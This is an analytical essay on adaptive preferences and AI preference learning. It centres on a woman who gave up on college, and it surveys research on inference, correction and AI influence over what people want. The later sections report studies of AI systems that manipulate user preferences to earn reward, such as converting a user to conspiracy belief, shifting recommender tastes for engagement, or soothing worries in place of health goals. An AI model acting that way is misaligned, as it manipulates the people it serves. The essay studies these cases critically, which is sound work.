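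Even a learner that knows all the options cannot work out the woman's preferences from her choices alone. Her choices would look the same if tailoring were worth −4 to her and farm work −2, and she tended to pick whatever she liked least. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that a preference for simpler explanations does not rule out absurd hypotheses like this one. We reject it because of what we already know about people, but a learner needs much more controversial assumptions to detect adaptation. A woman who never wanted college can leave the same record as one who wanted it, gave up hope and stopped wanting it.

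Most of these methods assume that people already know what is good for them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) instead considers a person who is still finding out what she likes while the system watches. The paper first assumes only that her choices improve until, on average, she does almost as well as if she had always picked the best option. The system can then learn which option she likes best, but it can't reliably learn how much she likes the others, because she might always choose the same option whether she loves it or doesn't care which one she gets.

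They prove a stronger result for people whose choices come to follow the exponential formula. The system's estimates of all the values then become accurate over time, but this is guaranteed only after the person has chosen every option at least once. The estimate for each option depends on the logarithm of how often she has chosen it, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A woman who can't go to college never chooses it, so the guarantee never applies to her. Abdel Sadek and colleagues add that knowing someone's favourite option may be of little use in a different environment, and opening the college would change her environment.

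Economists sometimes predict what people will choose under new conditions. Rawat and Rust describe a study that inferred what Danes want in a car from their behaviour under very high car taxes, then used the results to predict the effects of lower taxes. The study had choices to learn from because Danes buy cars despite the taxes. The prediction also relies on their tastes staying the same when taxes fall. That assumption is reasonable for cars, but adaptive preferences might well change when the constraint is lifted.

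Recommender systems, which select what billions of people see online, raise the same questions. Researchers often justify these systems by saying that they estimate users' preferences and recommend things that are good for users. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, argue that this justification treats satisfying preferences as the measure of welfare, although the field has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related. A recommender has a record of which videos it offered, so it need not make the mistaken learner's error about those options. It is much less likely to have information about what else the user could have done with her evening.

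### Correcting the preferences

One remedy is to launder the data by removing preferences that are unfit to count. *Laundering preferences* (Goodin, 1995) is mainly about sadists and bigots, but its method could also apply to adaptation. Goodin wants the reasons for ignoring a person's preference to come from her other preferences. We may discount a choice she made without important information, or a desire she wishes she didn't have. We may also appeal to preferences she holds only implicitly. Goodin borrows the example of a driver who won't wear a seat belt, although his life plans depend on staying healthy.

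If the woman wants a secure income and her neighbours' respect, and college is the best way to get both, Goodin can discount her low opinion of college without relying on anyone else's values. But if she wants nothing that college offers, or is glad she has stopped wanting it, his filter leaves that low opinion in place.

Letting her deeper preferences overrule the one she expresses is a value judgement. Goodin answers that the deeper preferences are still her own, and that policy-makers would only be disregarding a demand, not forcing her to do anything. He also expects people to be grateful later when the policy-makers have got it right. This is weak evidence, because if her preferences adapt to whatever she has, her gratitude may adapt too. Even a successful filter only deletes the low value for college. It doesn't restore the original 10, so the late learner ends up knowing no more than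 the careful one.

Informed preferences seem more promising, because they would replace the woman's actual preferences with better ones. Harsanyi counted the preferences a person would have if they knew all the relevant facts and reasoned with the greatest possible care. Richard Brandt counted desires that would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the facts. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes Peter Railton's view that what is good for someone must be something that would appeal to him, "at least if he were rational and aware".

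Information will help if the woman has given up on college because she falsely believes that women always fail the entrance exam. But full information may not undo adaptation. She may know the fees, the pass rates and what graduates earn, and still not want to go. Gabriel makes the general point using David Hume's view that someone can be fully informed and reason well, yet want anything, including things that harm them.

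Brandt intended his procedure to be free of value judgements, so if an adapted desire survives exposure to the facts, the procedure classes it as rational. Railton would instead consult a fully informed version of the woman about what she would want her actual self to want. This adviser would understand what college is like far better than the woman does, but she is still an improved version of the woman as she is now, and may care about the same things. If we gave the adviser the ambitions the woman had at eighteen, we would be deciding that those ambitions were the authentic ones. That may be right, but it is a value judgement, and nothing in the facts about college supports it.

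### Opening the college and looking again

An AI system could help widen the woman's options and see what she then does, instead of correcting the data. If she had only been making do, her new choices would quickly correct the learner's mistake. Even if she has talked herself out of college, the experiments by Sjåstad, Baumeister and Ent give some reason for hope, since their participants enjoyed a top score as much as anyone once they had it.

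A woman whose wants have really changed may stay away from the college even after it opens, though. If she enrols a year later, her old preference may have come back, she may have learned something from friends who went, or she may have adapted to her new options as she did to the old ones. If she never enrols, we can't tell whether she had a settled preference for tailoring or the college opened too late.

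This remedy assumes that preferences formed with more options deserve more weight, and someone has to decide which options are worth opening. Its defenders can say that it takes nothing away from her, since she can still be a tailor, and that it leaves the final choice to her. This answers the charge of paternalism well, but it doesn't settle who should pay. A village that can afford either a college place or a clinic needs to know how much each is worth before it opens either, and the late learner's data will favour the clinic.

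### Aiming at something other than preferences

If preferences can't be corrected, designers could give the AI system a different target. Gabriel considers aiming at a person's well-being, which he takes to include health, nutrition, shelter, education and self-respect, and draws on the capability approach of Sen and Nussbaum. A system that aimed at capabilities would have a reason to open the college whatever the woman had said about it, and would then leave her free not to go.

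Such a target requires a judgement about what is good for people. Economists rely on preferences partly to avoid making that judgement, and *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), which applies the capability approach to AI, accepts that avoiding it protects pluralism. Gabriel replies that people disagree less about the main elements of well-being than about which goals it is rational to have, and that measures based on capabilities have won some acceptance across cultures. His argument is more persuasive for basic schooling than for college. He still thinks the target is incomplete, because it doesn't specify how a system should weigh one person's interests against another's. He thinks AI should follow principles that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse.

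*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI should actively support human flourishing. Because it recognises that this could become paternalistic, it lets users decide what flourishing means for them. A user can authorise a system to help her live up to her long-term goals, but the system must not choose those goals. However, the goals may themselves have adapted to her constraints. If the woman's considered goal is to be a good tailor, the system will help her become one, and it has no obvious reason to mention college.

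Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align each AI system with standards that suit its social role. They accept learning preferences for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people usually know how to weigh the trade-offs, but they think a general assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. For the woman, the nearest human model might be a good careers adviser, who would tell her about the college even if she hadn't asked but wouldn't enrol her against her will.

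Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that everyone with a stake in what an adviser does should negotiate and agree on the standards for a good one. In the woman's village, this would include fathers who want their daughters at home and women who have themselves stopped thinking about college. They might all agree that a good adviser never mentions college.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, raise a similar objection to negotiated standards, which they think could end up endorsing the negotiators' bad values. They would train AI to solve the user's problem competently, within fixed limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. These limits would do the woman some good, because an AI that kept to them could not tell her that women always fail the exam, or exaggerate her chances to get her to apply, even for her own benefit. But Kazeev and Phan define success by the user's goal, so if she asks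 for help with her tailoring, a competent answer can be entirely about tailoring.

In reply to the charge that they are imposing their own values, Kazeev and Phan say that accuracy and the rule of law can be measured against something other than people's approval. They also say that their limits express what people, on reflection, want from AI. This second answer appeals to informed preferences, and it is more plausible here than it was for college, because a woman who has given up on an education can still want people to tell her the truth.

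## What happens when the AI itself changes what people want?

The learners in the college example only watched the woman's choices. An AI system can also affect what she wants, for instance by deciding which job adverts she sees or by talking to her every day. If its developers reward it for satisfying her preferences, it can score well either by giving her what she wants or by getting her to want something easier to provide.

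An AI could change what a person wants by narrowing her options. Suppose a job site shows a woman only adverts for clerical jobs. After a few months she concludes that nobody will hire her as an engineer, and she stops wanting to be one. This is Elster's mechanism. It is also covert influence in Colburn's sense if she would not keep her new preference after learning how the site picks its adverts.

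It could also persuade her, or get her used to something. Micah Carroll and colleagues at Berkeley give an example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. In training, the assistant learned that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits does. So it soothes them, and she ends up eating badly and feeling content. Alice hasn't adapted to a constraint, because healthy food is as easy to get as before. She resembles the fox only in having become easier to satisfy.

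Hiding options can also leave people ignorant instead of resigned. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026), a paper in economic theory, models people who find out what they like by trying things. They learn fastest when they try one good at a time, and may learn nothing if their experience is too uniform. A listener whose music app never plays jazz hasn't found out whether she likes it, and playing her some would solve her problem. The would-be engineer, however, knows what she gave up and needs to believe that the jobs are open to her.

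### Which preferences should count?

Carroll's model replaces the single fixed reward function of ordinary reinforcement learning with a family of reward functions, written R_θ, where θ represents the person's preferences and the beliefs and moods that affect her judgements. An action by the AI can change the world, θ, or both. If θ changes, the person may score the same outcome differently than she would have before, and the designer has to decide which score to use.

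In the main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob, who is not a believer, gives −100 to seeing a conspiracy theory and 10 to being left alone. One exposure turns him into a believer, who gives 100 to seeing more of them and −100 to going without. If the system adds up the scores that Bob gives at the time, showing him conspiracy theories for three steps earns

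−100 + 100 + 100 = 100,

while leaving him alone earns 30. The system therefore converts him. Over only two steps, converting him would earn 0 and leaving him alone 20, so a system that planned less far ahead would not bother.

The paper proves a more general result for cases with two possible sets of preferences, no element of chance and a change that can't be undone. If a person can be satisfied more on average in the long run with the new preferences than with the old ones, a system that plans far enough ahead will change her preferences, however much she dislikes the change at the time. Planning less far ahead causes other problems. For example, a system that looks only one step ahead will serve clickbait, which people click on now but which later makes them distrust everything the system recommends.

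Two more of the paper's examples help compare objectives. Derek, whose case is adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, longs to be a poet, but if his AI assistant encouraged him to become one, he would hate the life. Diana, tired and scrolling on the couch, doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising. Once she has exercised, though, she is glad of the nudges and wants them even for times when she is tired.

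The table applies the paper's eight objectives to Bob over three steps. The totals follow from the scores above.

| Preferences that count | Converting Bob | Leaving him alone | Where the objective goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| His current ones, at each step | 100 | 30 | Converts Bob |
| His final ones | 300 | 30 | Converts Bob, even if there is only one step |
| His initial ones | −300 | 30 | Keeps Bob a believer if he starts as one |
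| Those he would have had without the AI | −300 | 30 | Makes Derek a poet |
| His current ones, with all influence on them forbidden | Forbidden | 30 | Leaves Diana on the couch |
| His current ones, looking one step ahead | −100 (first step) | 10 (first step) | Serves clickbait |
| One set that the designers pick | −300 or 300 | 30 or −300 | Depends on picking the right set |
| Every set he could come to have | Forbidden | Allowed | Often allows only inaction |

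Under the last objective, the system may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person could reach. It therefore may not convert Bob, because although he would approve of the conversion as a believer, as a non-believer he would rather the system did nothing.

Some of these objectives resemble how AI systems are already trained. A recommender trained to maximise engagement over a long period roughly optimises for the preferences people have at each step. Training a chatbot on human ratings is closer to optimising for final preferences, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

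The paper concludes that all eight objectives either permit unwanted influence or are too cautious. One bad case is enough to show that an objective can fail, but the examples are tiny and the researchers chose the numbers, so they don't show how often it will. Whether an objective is too cautious is partly a matter of opinion. Someone who thinks software shouldn't change anyone's character may be happy with an objective that leaves Diana on the couch.

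The comparison between Bob and Diana is harder to dismiss. Their scores and the effects of the AI's actions are identical, yet many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana. A rule based only on the scores and how they change cannot do both. The designer has to know what the influence is about and judge whether it is good for people.

### Someone who has already adapted

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* mentions adaptive preferences only in passing. The following is an inference from its definitions, not one of its findings.

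Suppose the AI system first meets the woman in the college example after she has adapted, when she values tailoring at 4 and college at 1. Her "initial" preferences are then the adapted ones, and a system that scores outcomes by them has a reason to keep her in tailoring, and even to discourage her from changing her mind. Using the preferences she would have had without the AI leads to the same problem, because the college would have stayed closed and she would have gone on not wanting to attend. A system using that baseline would treat her deprivation as neutral and the revival of her ambition as interference.

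If the system's actions must be acceptable under every preference she could come to have, it may at least open the college, provided this takes nothing away from her. She can stay a tailor, so she is no worse off under any of those preferences. But the system must not persuade her to enroll, because enrolling would take her from a 4 to a 1 by her present preferences.

The objectives that permit influence would let the system revive her ambition, but they would equally let it teach her to love tailoring. If it could raise the value she places on tailoring from 4 to 10, she would score as highly as a woman who had always wanted to go to college and got in. The conversations needed to change her preference would also cost much less than a college place.

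So the rules that protect Bob from the AI work against her, because they are based on the assumption that people were all right before it arrived.

### What researchers have measured

The clearest numbers come from a simulation in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022). Simulated users picked items from a recommender's list for ten rounds. After each round, their tastes moved towards what they expected the recommender to offer, though they also gave weight to their existing tastes. The researchers made users with certain tastes more predictable, and predictable users engaged more, so the recommender could increase engagement by moving users towards those tastes.

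They then scored users' choices against three sets of tastes: the users' tastes at the time, their original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Original tastes | Tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans over all ten rounds | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
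| Plans over all ten rounds, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that planned furthest ahead satisfied people best when judged by the tastes it had given them, but worst when judged by the tastes they started with. The penalty reduced its engagement by about 30 per cent and removed most of the damage. The penalty worked nearly as well when the researchers trained the recommender on a model of users learned only from past lists and choices, which is all the data a real company would have.

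This is the only study here that measured preferences directly, which was possible because the researchers had specified them. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which manipulation benefits the recommender. They also built in adaptation by having their simulated users choose convenient tastes based on what they expect to be offered, which is closer to Elster's character planning than to the fox's sour grapes. The simulation therefore shows what a recommender would do to people who adapt, but it doesn't establish whether real people adapt.

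Experiments on real feeds mostly measure behaviour. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign for a socially beneficial purpose. The campaign changed what users did, the recommender learned from the change and rearranged their feeds, and users stayed more engaged after the campaign ended. The researchers traced this continued engagement to what the recommender had learned, using evidence such as which categories gained space in people's feeds. Users' preferences may therefore have stayed the same, even though their behaviour looked like a lasting change in taste.

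*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a five-week experiment at Netflix with eight groups of about a million users each. Each group saw more recommendations from one category, such as unscripted shows or films in a particular language, in place of others. This is a good way to measure how much recommendations affect what people watch. Netflix would have to stop favouring the category, offer everyone the same list and see whether the groups still chose differently to find out if recommendations also change what people like.

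Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, propose testing whether chatbots could have more influence than social media feeds. A chatbot can write a reply to a user's exact objection and may remember it in the next session, whereas a feed mostly selects from existing posts. Li, Jiang and Liu also warn that someone who keeps choosing the same thing may be showing the effect of earlier exposure rather than a fixed preference, which is a problem for any system that learns from those choices.

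*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) studied what happens when a chatbot tries to befriend its users. Researchers made five versions of the language model Llama 3.1, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking, and randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk to one of them for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The effects depended on both how relationship-seeking the model was and people's exposure to it. Because the assignment was random, the chatbot probably caused these effects. But they concern people's relationships with AI, and someone can grow attached to a chatbot without caring any less about her friends.

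*Constructive Alignment* cites two older studies of feelings and opinions. In a Facebook experiment on 689,003 people, changing their feeds changed the emotions they expressed. In the other study, people who left Facebook before the 2018 US election became less polarised, read less news and felt better. The second study measured opinions as well as behaviour, but a less polarised voter may still want the same things from a government.

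### Asking people which changes they endorse

One proposed safeguard is to let people judge the changes for themselves. The philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein suggest that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off by their own judgement afterwards. Richard Pettigrew, also a philosopher, objects that a manipulative nudge can produce the judgement that approves of it, as when a convert is delighted to have been converted. He would require people to approve of the nudge both before and after it.

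This rules out converting Bob. It might still allow the trainer to nudge Diana, because Pettigrew asks for a person's overall judgement, which gives some weight to what she will want at other times. Even on the couch, Diana may admit that she will later be glad she exercised.

But what a person endorses can also be adapted to her circumstances. Suppose an AI system offers to make the woman in the college example happier with tailoring. She has given up on college, so she agrees, and afterwards she is pleased. Now suppose it offers to make her ambitious again. She may refuse, because she grew up believing that ambition is unbecoming in a woman. If she does, then under Pettigrew's test the AI could deepen her resignation but not reverse it.

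AI systems don't have to leave people's wants alone, since we often ask others to change what we want. Someone who signs up for a course in classical music hopes to enjoy music that bores her now, though she can't say in advance which pieces. She endorses the teaching without having endorsed each change it will make in her. Teaching also usually passes Colburn's test, since a student who finds out how her teacher got her to love Bach can go on loving Bach.

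*Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2025) gives an example with even less intervention. A lawyer chose her career to please her parents, and doesn't realise she would rather paint until a colleague asks whether she had always seen herself as a lawyer. The question influences her, but it leaves her free to answer yes. Brown thinks recommendations can prompt this kind of self-examination too. He objects that current recommenders rely on signals such as likes, shares and viewing time, which reveal little about the desires people endorse on reflection. He wants users to be able to control these systems and find out why they recommend what they do.

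That would help people who are already curious about themselves. But the woman who has stopped thinking about college is unlikely to change a setting to hear about it, so what the system does without being asked matters a lot.

### Limiting how much and how fast

The authors of *Constructive Alignment*, Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran, combine endorsement with limits on influence. Their endorsement condition asks whether the person, judging by her preferences at the end, would rather things had gone differently. By itself, this would approve of Bob's conversion, so they also restrict how far the AI may move people's preferences. Let θ_t now stand for a person's preferences at time t, π for the way the AI system behaves, and π₀ for some baseline behaviour. The gap between them is

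Δ(t) = d(E[θ_t | π], E[θ_t | π₀]),

where d is a measure of distance and E means the expected value. A system is acceptable only if

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every t.

B is a budget for total influence, and Kanwal and Tran intend δ_max as a speed limit.

As written, the formula doesn't quite do what it is meant to do. The second condition limits how far someone may be from the baseline at any moment, so a system could move her the full distance on the first day. To limit speed, the condition would have to restrict how much the gap grows from one step to the next. The sum also counts a change again at every step for as long as it lasts. Suppose each step is a month. If a chatbot gives someone a craze of size 4 that is over in a month, that adds 4 to the sum. If a tutor gives her a love of reading of the same size, that adds 48 over a year. And because the formula compares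 expected values, a system that is equally likely to push her far to the left or far to the right in politics might count as having no influence at all.

These faults look fixable, and Kanwal and Tran offer the formula as a sketch, without experiments. The choice of baseline is a more fundamental problem. They concede that comparing a system against no intervention is not enough when people's existing preferences reflect structural harm such as discrimination, and that intervention may then be necessary. They also allow the baseline to vary, so that an educational system, for example, could be compared with a human tutor.

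This flexibility could help the woman in the college example. If the baseline is a good careers adviser, who might have revived her interest in college, then a system that never mentions college moves her away from the baseline, and its silence counts as influence. But somebody has to decide that an adviser who mentions college is the right comparison, because the formula doesn't specify the baseline.

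Kanwal and Tran also require a system that is unsure what someone wants to preserve or widen their options instead of acting on its best guess. This applies to the careful learner, which is completely uncertain what college is worth to her. But it does little for her if the system is the late learner, which is confident that she doesn't want to go.
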